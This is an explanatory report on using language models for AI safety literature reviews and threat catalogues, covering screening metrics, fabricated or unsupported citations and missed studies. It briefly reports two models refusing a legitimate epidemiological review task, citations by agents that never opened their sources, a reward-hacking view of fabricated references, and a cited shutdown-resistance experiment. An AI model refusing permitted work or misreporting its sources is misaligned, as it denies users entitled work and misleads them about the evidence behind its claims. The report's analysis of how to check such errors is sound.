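# Using language models to review AI safety literature and catalogue threats: errors and how to check for them

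## Literature reviews, threat catalogues and what is handed to a language model

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in answer to a prompt. AI safety researchers now use language models to help with literature reviews and threat catalogues. A literature review finds the papers on a question and summarizes their results. A threat catalogue lists ways in which an AI system, or AI in general, could cause harm. Developers, auditors and regulators use these catalogues to decide what to test for and where to put controls, so they can overlook a threat that the catalogue leaves out.

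This work takes people a long time when they do it unaided. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 195 completed reviews, which took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication and had about five authors each. It also cites an estimate of roughly $141,000 in staff costs for a single review.

The number of papers to review is also growing. The preprint server arXiv, where much AI research first appears, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). arXiv then capped submissions per author as a stopgap, but the total still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). These totals cover every subject on arXiv, including physics and mathematics, so they are only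 a rough guide to the growth of AI safety research. Boboris attributes part of the rise to AI tools that make research faster, so some of the papers that language models are used to review were written with the help of such models.

Language models are also more convenient than earlier machine-learning tools, which needed training data and a newly built model for each application. A researcher can give a language model a new task just by describing it in a prompt, as *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* points out.

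### The steps of a systematic review

A systematic review is a literature review that follows a written protocol for searching, selecting and summarising studies, so that others can check and repeat it. The steps are much the same in every field. A recent example, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, reviewed experiments in which people worked with generative AI. Although AI agents carried out nearly all of the review, it followed the usual steps.

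Reviewers begin by setting a question and rules for which studies can answer it. Vaccaro and colleagues asked when people and AI perform better together than apart. They included only original, peer-reviewed experiments in English that measured how well people did alone and how well they did with AI. At this stage, a model can propose a sharper question or point out a vague criterion. *Systematic review automation technologies*, a 2014 article, treats the question and protocol as creative work for people, and the rest as technical work that a machine can carry out like a recipe. That division looks less clear now, because protocols evidently leave more to interpretation than a recipe should. Cruz and colleagues cite a test of 18 language models on three reviews in which the amount of work saved depended strongly on how the reviewers had worded their eligibility criteria.

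Reviewers then search for papers by listing synonyms for each concept in the question, joining the synonyms with OR and the concepts with AND. The search is meant to miss little, so it also returns many irrelevant records. Vaccaro and colleagues started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. Their system then followed citations forwards and backwards from every paper that passed the full-text check, which brought the total to 15,495 records. A model can draft the search string or trace the citations. *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* examines a more ambitious option, in which the model replaces the usual search filter by reading the database records itself.

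Screening means deciding which of these records are relevant, first from the title and abstract and then from the full text. Here the model receives the criteria and a record, and returns a decision, often with a reason. In the example, the first pass cut 15,495 records to 2,403, and the second cut those to 420.

The next step is data extraction, in which someone copies the needed facts from each study into a fixed form. Vaccaro and colleagues extracted means, standard deviations, numbers of participants and features of the task, which gave them 1,955 measurements of an effect. The last step, synthesis, combines the results statistically or in prose. A model can run the calculations and write the summary. Models are better at some of these steps than at others. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, a tutorial from July 2026, reports that AI tools perform reasonably well on search strategies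 but have left out outcomes and made up numbers during extraction.

The order of the steps affects which errors can be corrected later. Someone reading the full text can still notice that a paper was wrongly included at screening, but later steps can't recover a paper that the search missed.

### How people build a threat catalogue

Threat catalogues have no protocol as settled as this one. Their authors fix a scope (one system, or AI in general), collect candidate threats, write an entry for each, merge duplicates and sort the entries into a taxonomy, a set of defined categories. Some also build a risk register, which adds a likelihood, a severity and an owner to every entry. A model can help at each step by proposing threats from a description of the system, pulling risks out of papers, spotting duplicate entries, assigning categories and drafting ratings.

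Candidate threats can come from published literature, expert judgement or past incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists examples of catalogues that start from incidents, including one with 499 reported failures of generative AI. It also describes a six-stage framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that begins with risk identification. A threat missed at that stage never reaches the later ones, which are thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance.

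The MIT AI Risk Repository is a catalogue that people built from published literature, and *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of how they did it. In April 2024 the team searched the database Scopus and seven preprint servers for documents that combined a term for AI, a term such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and a term such as "risk" or "harm". They also followed citations and asked experts what they had missed. These steps produced 17,288 unique records, of which 91 reached full-text assessment and 43 qualified. Only 21 of the 43 came from the database search, while 13 came from citations and 9 from experts. Recommendations up to December 2025 added another 31 documents, for a total of 74.

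Two of the team's reviewers screened the records with ASReview, a program that learns from their decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the top of the list. They planned to stop once several conditions were met, including that the last 50 records were all irrelevant and that four papers they already knew to be important had appeared. Three of the four appeared, but the fourth was several thousand places further down, which the team attributed to a bug. When they switched to another ranking model, the paper appeared within the first two records. If they had not named key papers in advance, they would have had no sign from the ranking that anything was missing.

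Five authors then copied the risks from each document into a database, keeping the original wording and noting the page. The March 2026 publication gives 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Because the frameworks overlap, the same danger can appear several times under different names, so the number of separate dangers must be smaller. One name can also cover different dangers. For example, "privacy" can mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or it can mean freedom from government surveillance.

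Two taxonomies classify the entries. The team built each one by taking a published classification, trying to sort the extracted risks with it, changing the categories where risks did not fit, and repeating this until the categories no longer needed changing. The Causal Taxonomy records whether the source presents a human or an AI system as the cause, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each of these also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by type of harm into seven domains (such as discrimination and toxicity, or malicious actors and misuse) and 24 subdomains. For example, a person using a language model to write fake news for political gain is classified as human, intentional and post-deployment in the Causal Taxonomy. The same risk could fit under misinformation or misuse in the Domain Taxonomy,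 and the coders had to choose the single most relevant place.

The starting classification for the domains covered only language models and had six areas. The risks that most often failed to fit it concerned the safety and failures of AI systems, security attacks, and competition and governance. The six areas had no place for AI system safety, failures and limitations, which became a seventh domain and now appears in over three quarters of the frameworks.

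The Repository was compiled carefully, but it has weaknesses that matter if it is used as a standard for judging models. A single person coded each risk, with discussion where needed. Nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. It also doesn't give the likelihood or severity of each risk, as a risk register would.

It does show how much human authors leave out. The average framework mentions 8 of the 24 subdomains, omitting two thirds of them, and the broadest mentions 20, omitting a sixth. An older figure, that the most thorough framework overlooked about 30% of risks, is still in circulation. It comes from MIT's announcement of the first release, reproduced in Price (2024), *New Research Resource From MIT CSAIL*, and that release drew on 43 frameworks. In the 2026 data, only 3% of frameworks mention AI welfare and 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting.

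These numbers are only a rough measure of error. Thirteen of the 74 documents deal only with large language models, so they did not need to list everything. The numbers can also understate what was missed, because a single entry is enough for a subdomain to count as covered, and a danger that all 74 frameworks overlooked does not appear in the figures. Still, a model whose draft list covered a dozen subdomains would have scored above the average published framework on this measure.

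The AI Incident Database collects real events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, whereas the Repository lists harms that might occur. A program sorted 988 of the database's incidents by the MIT taxonomies.

### Four degrees of delegation

Attempts to grade automation in reviews are older than the current models. In 2019, *A question of trust* graded automation in systematic reviews on a scale like the one engineers use for autonomous vehicles. For tracing errors, it is most useful to know who makes the final decision on each item, and delegation can be divided into four degrees on that basis.

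A model can be limited to suggesting search terms, rankings of abstracts or possible threats, with a person accepting or rejecting each suggestion. But when a stopping rule ends screening partway down a ranked list, the ranking determines which records nobody screens. In the MIT search, software using a simpler kind of machine learning than a language model ranked the records, and nobody screened the lowest-ranked 9,343, which were 54% of the total.

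Reviews normally have two people who judge each record independently and then settle their disagreements. A language model can take the place of one of them. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* describes early studies of this arrangement as encouraging, but adds that several of them relied on language models to assess their own outputs, which is a weak test. A second reviewer protects against errors by judging independently, so letting the person see the model's answer first weakens that protection.

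When the model is the sole reviewer, no person judges the same items, though people may write the criteria and look over a sample. *ReviewPilot* (2026) falls between this arrangement and the previous one. Its users set the eligibility criteria and the extraction form in conversation with the system, agents screen the papers and extract the data, and the researchers are still supposed to inspect the decisions. How much they inspect in practice will depend on how many decisions there are.

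Finally, a model can run the whole process as an agent, carrying out a chain of steps with tools such as search services and code, and feeding the output of one step into the next. Cruz and colleagues' PARIS system has a conductor that directs 15 specialised agents from the research question to a draft manuscript. It halts at three points so that a person can rule on borderline papers, the adequacy of the collection and the outline. When the team audited two runs, they found unrecorded and delegated decisions at these checkpoints, so including the checkpoints in the design does not guarantee that a person makes each decision.

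Vaccaro and colleagues went further and kept human involvement to a minimum throughout. They checked 30 papers at each of three steps (screening, full-text review and extraction) and had an agent from a different model family check further samples. They call their own checks a sanity check, which is about right. If 2% of the papers the agent rejected at first screening, around 260, were wrongly rejected, a random sample of 30 rejections would miss all of them more than half the time.

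Full delegation is attractive because it looks much cheaper. Cruz and colleagues cite an agent system with a median cost of $22.65 per review, against the $141,000 estimate for a human team. The comparison overstates the saving, since somebody still has to check the agent's result, and the rules on responsible use of AI in reviews leave the human authors answerable for it.

### Precision, recall and kappa

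Studies of this work often use three measures. Suppose a reviewer and a model each mark 10 of 100 records as relevant, and 5 records are on both lists. In the table, precision and recall are calculated with the reviewer's marks taken as correct.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the selected items that are in fact relevant | 5 of 10, or 50% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of all relevant items that were selected | 5 of 10, or 50% |
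| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44 |

The two raters both marked 5 of the 100 records and both left 85 unmarked, so their raw agreement is 90%. Two raters who each picked 10 records at random would agree on about 82, since both would mark about 1 and both would leave about 81 unmarked. Kappa measures only the agreement beyond that level. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

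Raw agreement is most misleading when relevant items are rare, as they usually are in reviews. A model that rejected all 100 records would still agree with the reviewer on 90 of them, with a kappa of 0 and a recall of 0. In the MIT search, where 91 of 7,945 screened records went on to full-text reading, a program that rejected everything would have matched nearly 99% of the team's decisions. Before they started, the two MIT reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 random records (91%), but because so few records were relevant, this is little evidence that they would recognise the same frameworks. Cruz and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-4 matched people's accuracy on some tasks, but its accuracy fell once the evaluators allowed for chance agreement and for the imbalance between relevant and irrelevant records.

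Measuring recall requires knowing which items are relevant. Reviewers estimate it with a reference set of items already known to be relevant, such as the four key papers in the MIT search. A reference set is harder to build for threats because there is no complete list to draw from.

Delegated reviews and catalogues can go wrong in several distinct ways:

- Fabricated references, which are citations to works that do not exist.
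- Unsupported citations, where the work is real but does not say what the text cites it for.
- Missed studies, which are relevant papers that the search or the screening loses.
- Inapplicable threats, which are entries for harms that could not plausibly arise in the system or setting in question.
- Missing threats, which are real dangers that never make it onto the list.
- Misleading categories, which put unlike things together or like things apart.
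- Biases and shared errors, where a model leans one way, or several models make the same mistake on the same item more often than chance would produce.

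## Sources that do not exist or do not say what is claimed

Citations can go wrong in three ways, and a check that catches one can miss the others. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) reproduce a fabricated reference from a 2025 paper on computing education. The reference gives the title "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study" and a starting page in a conference's 2020 proceedings, but no article starts on that page, and they found no work with that title.

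A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets some of its details wrong. The same 2025 paper cites a real study of programming with Copilot, but gives the wrong year and names three people as authors who did not write it. A feature in *Nature* (2026) describes a similar case. The researcher Guillaume Cabanac found a citation whose title resembled that of one of his preprints, which he had never formally published. The citation listed the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI (a publication's unique identifier) did not lead to the preprint.

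A citation can have the correct bibliographic details and still not support the claim it is cited for. For example, a threat catalogue might state that AI models resist being shut down and cite an experiment in which one model did so under one unusual set of instructions. The citation would pass a database lookup, and only someone who read the paper would notice that the claim is too broad.

The first two errors are hard to separate, because a reference with enough wrong details no longer identifies any work. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, counts a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still leads to the intended work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different one. Other researchers define the categories differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

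### Writing from memory and searching first

A model working from memory has no index of papers to consult, so it produces a reference the way it produces any other text, by generating words that are likely to follow the ones before. The training data repeat a famous paper's reference so often that the likely words are also the correct ones. For an obscure paper, the model may have learned only what references in that field usually look like, so it supplies a plausible title, familiar surnames and a suitable journal. When the model has learned only part of a reference, it gets some of the details wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) notes that in earlier studies of real papers, models got titles right most often and DOIs least often.

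*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models fabricate references without web search. The share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, to 98.4% for the worst. But Claude Opus 4.8 answered only about half the prompts, so about one in five of the references it supplied must have been fabricated. The five newest models, all from 2026, fabricated the reference in 35.3% of their responses and got every detail right in 31.8%.

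The wording of a request also affects fabrication. Naboulsi put 900 questions on case law, science and medicine to raw and post-trained versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained versions, a change 47.8 percentage points above the change in the raw versions. Asking for a longer answer had a weaker effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

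Models may fabricate references because developers reward answers that look well sourced, and a fake reference looks as good as a real one to anybody who doesn't check it. Naboulsi considers this possible but unproven, since the models may just be following the instruction to cite something. Either way, telling a model without search to add a source to every entry in a threat catalogue encourages fabrication.

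Leaving out the demand for sources can also lead to errors. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems write 36 academic-style documents. Stricter citation requirements went with more invalid references, while unconstrained prompts more often led to unsupported claims about concepts. The sample is small, but the trade-off is plausible because a model writing from memory has no source text to check its claims against, whether or not it adds references.

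A model that searches first can copy titles and addresses from pages that exist instead of composing them, but it sometimes makes mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three models with web search the title and author of each of 931 papers and asked for a formatted reference. The models got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct.

If the errors had fallen at random across the nine fields, about a fifth of the references would have been fully correct. The actual share was higher, so the errors must cluster. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the model sometimes substituted another paper, which made the author, title and venue all wrong together, and at other times got a single field wrong.

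Accuracy was also 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that models rely on memory even when they can search, though search engines may also be slow to index new papers. Either problem would make errors more likely in reviews of AI safety, where much of the relevant work is recent.

Search does much less to prevent unsupported citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. The scoring was probably somewhat harsh, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and another language model, acting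 as judge, failed any claim it was unsure about. Even so, the gap between working links and supported claims is too large for these choices to explain easily.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. They attribute the drop to the model having to track which fact came from which page, which it gets wrong more often as the number of pages grows.

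Another reason is that agents cite pages they have not opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the records of two agents and found that GPT Luna 5.6 had opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. An excerpt that short is enough to show that a paper exists and what it is about, but it usually leaves out the conditions under which a result holds.

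Research systems made of several agents add another source of error, because each agent works from another agent's summary. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They traced errors through three open-source systems by checking each agent's output against its input. The MS-Agent agent that summarized single documents made mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences, while the agent in Nvidia's AI-Q that summarized all the documents from a search together made mistakes in 62%.

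The two systems use different models, so the number of documents may not account for the whole difference. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report came from the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material did not support. The rest were supported statements with missing or incomplete citations, or statements based on notes that had no source.

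### How many reach published papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of non-existent citations, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The papers date from 2020 to 2025, so they cover almost three years before ChatGPT's release.

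They looked up each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, such as news articles, and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They searched Google Scholar for these and accepted a reference if they found the work itself or several papers citing the same title.

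Some references to real works remain unmatched even after this procedure, because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the unmatched share before language models came into wide use, when it was stable, and counted only the later excess over that level. They did not label any single reference as fabricated. The table gives their estimates for August 2025.

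| Corpus | Papers | References | Excess share | Excess references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Extending these trends to the end of the year gives an estimate of 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025. The true number is probably higher, because the method checks only titles and so misses citations that pair a real title with false authors. The Google Scholar step also misses a fabricated reference once several papers have copied it. The rates were markedly higher in the social sciences and computer science than in other fields.

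The evidence that language models caused the rise is strong, though indirect. Zhao and colleagues estimated from the wording of abstracts how heavily authors on arXiv had used language models. Subfields with more AI-assisted writing had more non-existent citations, with a correlation of 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers showed the same pattern. The timing also fits, since the share began to rise in 2023 and grew fastest from mid-2024.

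That second date doesn't quite fit the view that search cures fabrication. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the acceleration may come from new AI search and research assistants, which gather citations automatically. These tools could fabricate less often per reference and still cause the acceleration if they supply far more references.

False references are spread across many papers rather than concentrated among a few careless authors, and most affected papers contain one or two among many real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. Rates were higher among solo authors, small teams and authors with few earlier publications.

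Existing safeguards stopped only a minority of non-existent citations. arXiv moderators rejected papers containing them more often than other papers, but an estimated 78.8% of the citations still got through. This is not very surprising, because moderators don't set out to check reference lists. Journal editors and reviewers did no better. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into their published versions and found that 85.3% of the non-existent citations were still there.

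A second audit of PubMed Central found a far lower rate of fabricated references. According to Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, Topaz and colleagues tried to verify 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones, or about one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues' rate for August 2025 is about one in 370. The main reason for the gap is probably that Topaz and colleagues checked references that came with a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper will often lack. They also covered a longer period.

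In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). Software flagged suspicious references in 2,950 papers. The team checked these by hand and confirmed at least one false reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, 3.7% of papers had one. The team also counted references that resemble a real paper but have at least two key details wrong, so some of the 295 papers contain corrupted references but no wholly invented ones. But they mainly checked references to these conferences and to arXiv, and would have missed an invented journal article.

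The company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Its staff confirmed 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers, about 1% of the total, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Three to five reviewers had read each of these papers. Much AI safety work appears at these conferences and on arXiv, but none of the studies gives a separate count for safety papers. Still, anyone who uses a model to collect references from hundreds of recent papers should expect some of the references to be false before the model adds any errors.

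### Policy and business documents about AI

The best-documented case outside research papers is South Africa's draft national AI policy, which the government published for comment on 10 April 2026. News24 then discovered that several of the academic journals the draft cited did not exist, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced that he was withdrawing the draft. Internal inquiries had confirmed the false sources, and he said these sources had compromised the policy's credibility, according to the government news service's *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

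The cabinet approved the withdrawal on 5 June, as SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports, and the formal notice followed on 12 June. *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the new draft has been delayed until March 2027. The false references left readers unable to tell which proposals had evidence behind them, though they did not prove that any of the proposals were wrong. Correcting the problem will have taken about a year.

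A KPMG report on AI drew a similar complaint in the same month. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026), an article on the technology site TechRadar, covers the complaint and a warning from GPTZero about the growth of false citations. GPTZero sells tools for detecting AI text, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The KPMG case also has no official confirmation comparable to the South African minister's.

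### Is the problem shrinking?

Fabricated references may well become rare soon, because a program can usually look up whether a work exists. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) describes a tool that searches six sources for each reference, without any AI, and typically leaves 5 to 10 references per paper for a person to check.

That last step is still necessary. When the software used by Sakai and colleagues flagged four or more references in a paper, at least one was false about three quarters of the time. When it flagged only one, that reference was false about 5% of the time, and most of the other flags came from errors in reading the PDF or matching the title.

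Looking up a paper's official record can also repair corrupted details in a reference. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool that fetches these records and had the models revise their references against them. The share of fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Revision worked best as a separate step after the search, when it introduced errors into only 0.8% of what had been correct, compared with 4.8% when the model searched and revised in a single step.

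Models have also improved. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce a completely fabricated citation, although its references still had wrong authors and invalid DOIs. They expect full fabrications to disappear. On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly roundup on research integrity, led with the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past".

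Published papers don't show the decline yet. Denny and colleagues confirmed 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of the main computing-education symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, where 2.3% of papers had at least one. The numbers are small, and authors probably wrote most of the 2026 papers in 2025, so those papers would not reflect a recent improvement.

*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that fabrication by free and low-cost models in legal work is probably not falling. It also found that AI agents are getting better at checking citations but still make too many mistakes for use in court. Full fabrications are likely to become uncommon among researchers who use a strong model with search and look up the citations afterwards, but people who skip both steps will keep producing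 them.

There is no comparable trend for unsupported citations. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, newer versions were sometimes worse than the ones they replaced. The share of supported claims fell from 77% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 54% with Opus 4.6, and from 59% with GPT-5.2 to 48% with GPT-5.4. For Claude Sonnet, it rose from 52% to 59%.

In the newest measurement, from October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues looked for a subtler version of the error, in which a conclusion has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than they allow. For example, an agent may turn a result from one experiment into a general rule, or combine three separate findings into a claim that nobody has tested. For each conclusion, one agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the overstatement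 from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as material.

On one of the four sets of questions, GPT Sol 5.6 materially overstated 27% of its conclusions, Claude Opus 5.5 52% and Gemini Deep Research 93%. The shares severely overstated were 2%, 4% and 35%, respectively. These figures may be too high. A person who scored a sample of 73 conclusions agreed with the judge on 62% of those it had marked as materially overstated. Two human scorers also disagreed with each other fairly often, since how much hedging a sentence needs is partly a matter of taste.

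People overstate their sources too. Denny and colleagues mention an earlier analysis in which computing-education authors did not always represent the conclusions of cited papers accurately. The only direct comparison between models and people among these sources is a study by Peters and Chin-Yee, cited by Singha Roy and colleagues. It covered about 4,900 summaries and found that language models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralize as people's. The study dates from 2025, so the gap may have changed.

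Singha Roy and colleagues reduced overstatement by giving two agents the full text of the documents the agents had cited and telling them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. Material overstatement fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either the full text or the instruction alone reduced it much less. A reviewer can copy this by supplying the papers instead of letting the agent work from search results, though the agent will then have much more text to process.

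### False sources in a threat catalogue

Threat catalogues build on one another. The MIT AI Risk Repository, for example, builds on 74 frameworks. Suppose a model drafts a list of threats and cites a nonexistent paper in support of one. A second team copies the entry with its reference, and a third team copies it from the second. The threat now appears in three lists with the same citation, but none of them contains real evidence for it. Anyone who counts how many frameworks mention each threat will find that the copies make this one look better established. Tay warns of the same effect in literature reviews, where repeated summaries of one unreliable paper can look like a consensus.

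Copying also makes the false reference harder to detect. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. A checker who searches for the title will get a result, so they have to open the work itself to confirm it exists.

In the biomedical study, the references that models fabricated were rarely ones already in circulation. So if two catalogues contain the same false reference, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third.

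A threat can be real even if the source cited for it is false. The model may have cited an invented paper for a threat that real papers describe well, and deleting the entry would then leave a gap in the catalogue. It is better to mark the entry as unsupported and look for genuine evidence before deciding whether to delete it.

Unsupported citations are likely to do more harm over time than citations to nonexistent papers, because checking that the source exists does not catch them. For example, one catalogue may describe the experiment in which one model resisted shutdown and mention the unusual instructions it was given. A second catalogue may shorten the entry to "models resist shutdown", and a risk register based on the second may then give the threat a high likelihood for a system that nobody would ever instruct in that way. All three cite the same real paper. The MIT team records original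 wording and page numbers, which lets a later compiler compare an entry with its source in a minute or two.

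## Relevant studies that the review leaves out

A reader can find false references in a review by looking up each one, but only someone who already knows a relevant study will notice from the text that it is missing. Screening leaves a record of the rejected papers, but the record can run to thousands of entries, and rereading them all would take as long as screening by hand.

Small losses at each step also add up. If the search finds 90% of the relevant studies, title-and-abstract screening keeps 90% of those, and full-text screening keeps 90% of the remainder, the review includes only about 73% of the relevant studies. Good recall at one step therefore doesn't guarantee good recall for the whole review.

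### Where a review loses studies

A keyword search finds only papers that use the searcher's words. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of whether language models share human researchers' taste in ideas, needed a collection of papers on code generation. Filtering the OpenAlex database by keyword found only a small fraction of the papers cited by authoritative surveys of the area. The team followed citations instead, because much of the work that an area builds on doesn't use the area's name.

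*Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar gap. A system that read a whole paper and then repeatedly followed its bibliography had about ten times the recall of keyword queries. A reviewer who starts with only a question may gain less, since they have no bibliography to follow at first.

The database may also lack the study. Among the four research areas in *IdeaTaste*, coverage was lowest for automated research, where the surveys cite the most work from 2026. A preprint from a few weeks ago has few citations to follow, and an index may not yet list it under the right area. AI safety research has the same problem, and some of it appears in blog posts and company reports that scholarly databases often omit. In the MIT search for AI risk frameworks, fewer than half of the qualifying documents came from the database search.

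A review can also leave out a study if a tool ranks it too low and passes on only the top of the list. This nearly happened to one of the MIT team's four key papers.

Prompt wording makes a large difference at the screening step. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 open-weight models on a review of methods for automating reviews. They scored the models with F2, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. Asking whether an abstract met the inclusion criteria raised F2 by 17% over a generic question about relevance. Also asking the model to reason about the exclusion criteria brought the gain to 28.8%.

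*Beyond Accuracy* (Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata, 2026) found that models were 5.55 percentage points less accurate when given only titles and keywords than when given only abstracts. Adding the title and keywords to the abstract made almost no difference. AI safety blog posts often have no abstract, so a reviewer who screens them by title alone is more likely to miss relevant ones.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When Zabaleta and Lin tested full-text screening, large models with long context windows nearly always returned a usable yes or no. Smaller models and those with short windows did so as little as 40% of the time.

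For their own review in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that counted any answer without a recognisable decision as a rejection. This default is risky because a formatting problem can remove a relevant study without anyone having judged it. It would be safer to have a person screen the papers with unusable answers.

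### Seven reviews of dangerous pathogens

*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) is one of the largest comparisons with human experts. It uses literature reviews by the Pathogen Epidemiology Review Group at Imperial College London, which studies pathogens with high epidemic potential. The research team built AgentSLR, a system that carries out the steps of such a review with a language model, and ran it on 16,248 articles that the group's reviewers had already screened, covering seven pathogens. At the first step, the model received the review's aims, the criteria and an abstract, and had to reason through them before deciding.

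The team tested five models. They also tried Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but both refused the task. The team suspects that safety filters misclassified epidemiological terms as signs of dangerous intent. Reviews of AI misuse could trigger the same filters, since their abstracts describe weapons and cyberattacks.

The most detailed results are for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It had a title-and-abstract recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.79. The table's last column gives its recall when it skipped the abstracts and screened every full text, using stricter criteria.

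| Pathogen | Precision, title and abstract | Recall, title and abstract | Recall, full text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marburg | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Ebola | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Lassa | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| SARS | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Zika | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| MERS | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Nipah | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

These figures probably make the model look better than it was. The published precision, recall and F1 (a score that combines the two) are consistent only if the team calculated each measure separately for relevant and irrelevant papers, then averaged the two results. With that method, a program that rejected every paper would have a recall of 0.50, because it would score 0 on the relevant papers and 1 on the irrelevant ones. The model's recall of 0.72 could therefore mean that it kept as few as 44% of the relevant papers, if it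 made no mistakes on the irrelevant ones. The real share is probably between 44% and 72%.

The other models scored between 0.59 (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 0.75 (Kimi K2.5). GPT-5.2 scored only 0.61, although a complete review with it cost about 96 times as much as one with gpt-oss-120b, so a more expensive model doesn't necessarily miss less.

Recall also varied between pathogens, from 0.64 for Marburg to 0.77 for Zika, with the same model and method. Nipah was among the hardest pathogens to screen by abstract but among the easiest to screen by full text. The team infers from this that the abstracts left out information the model needed.

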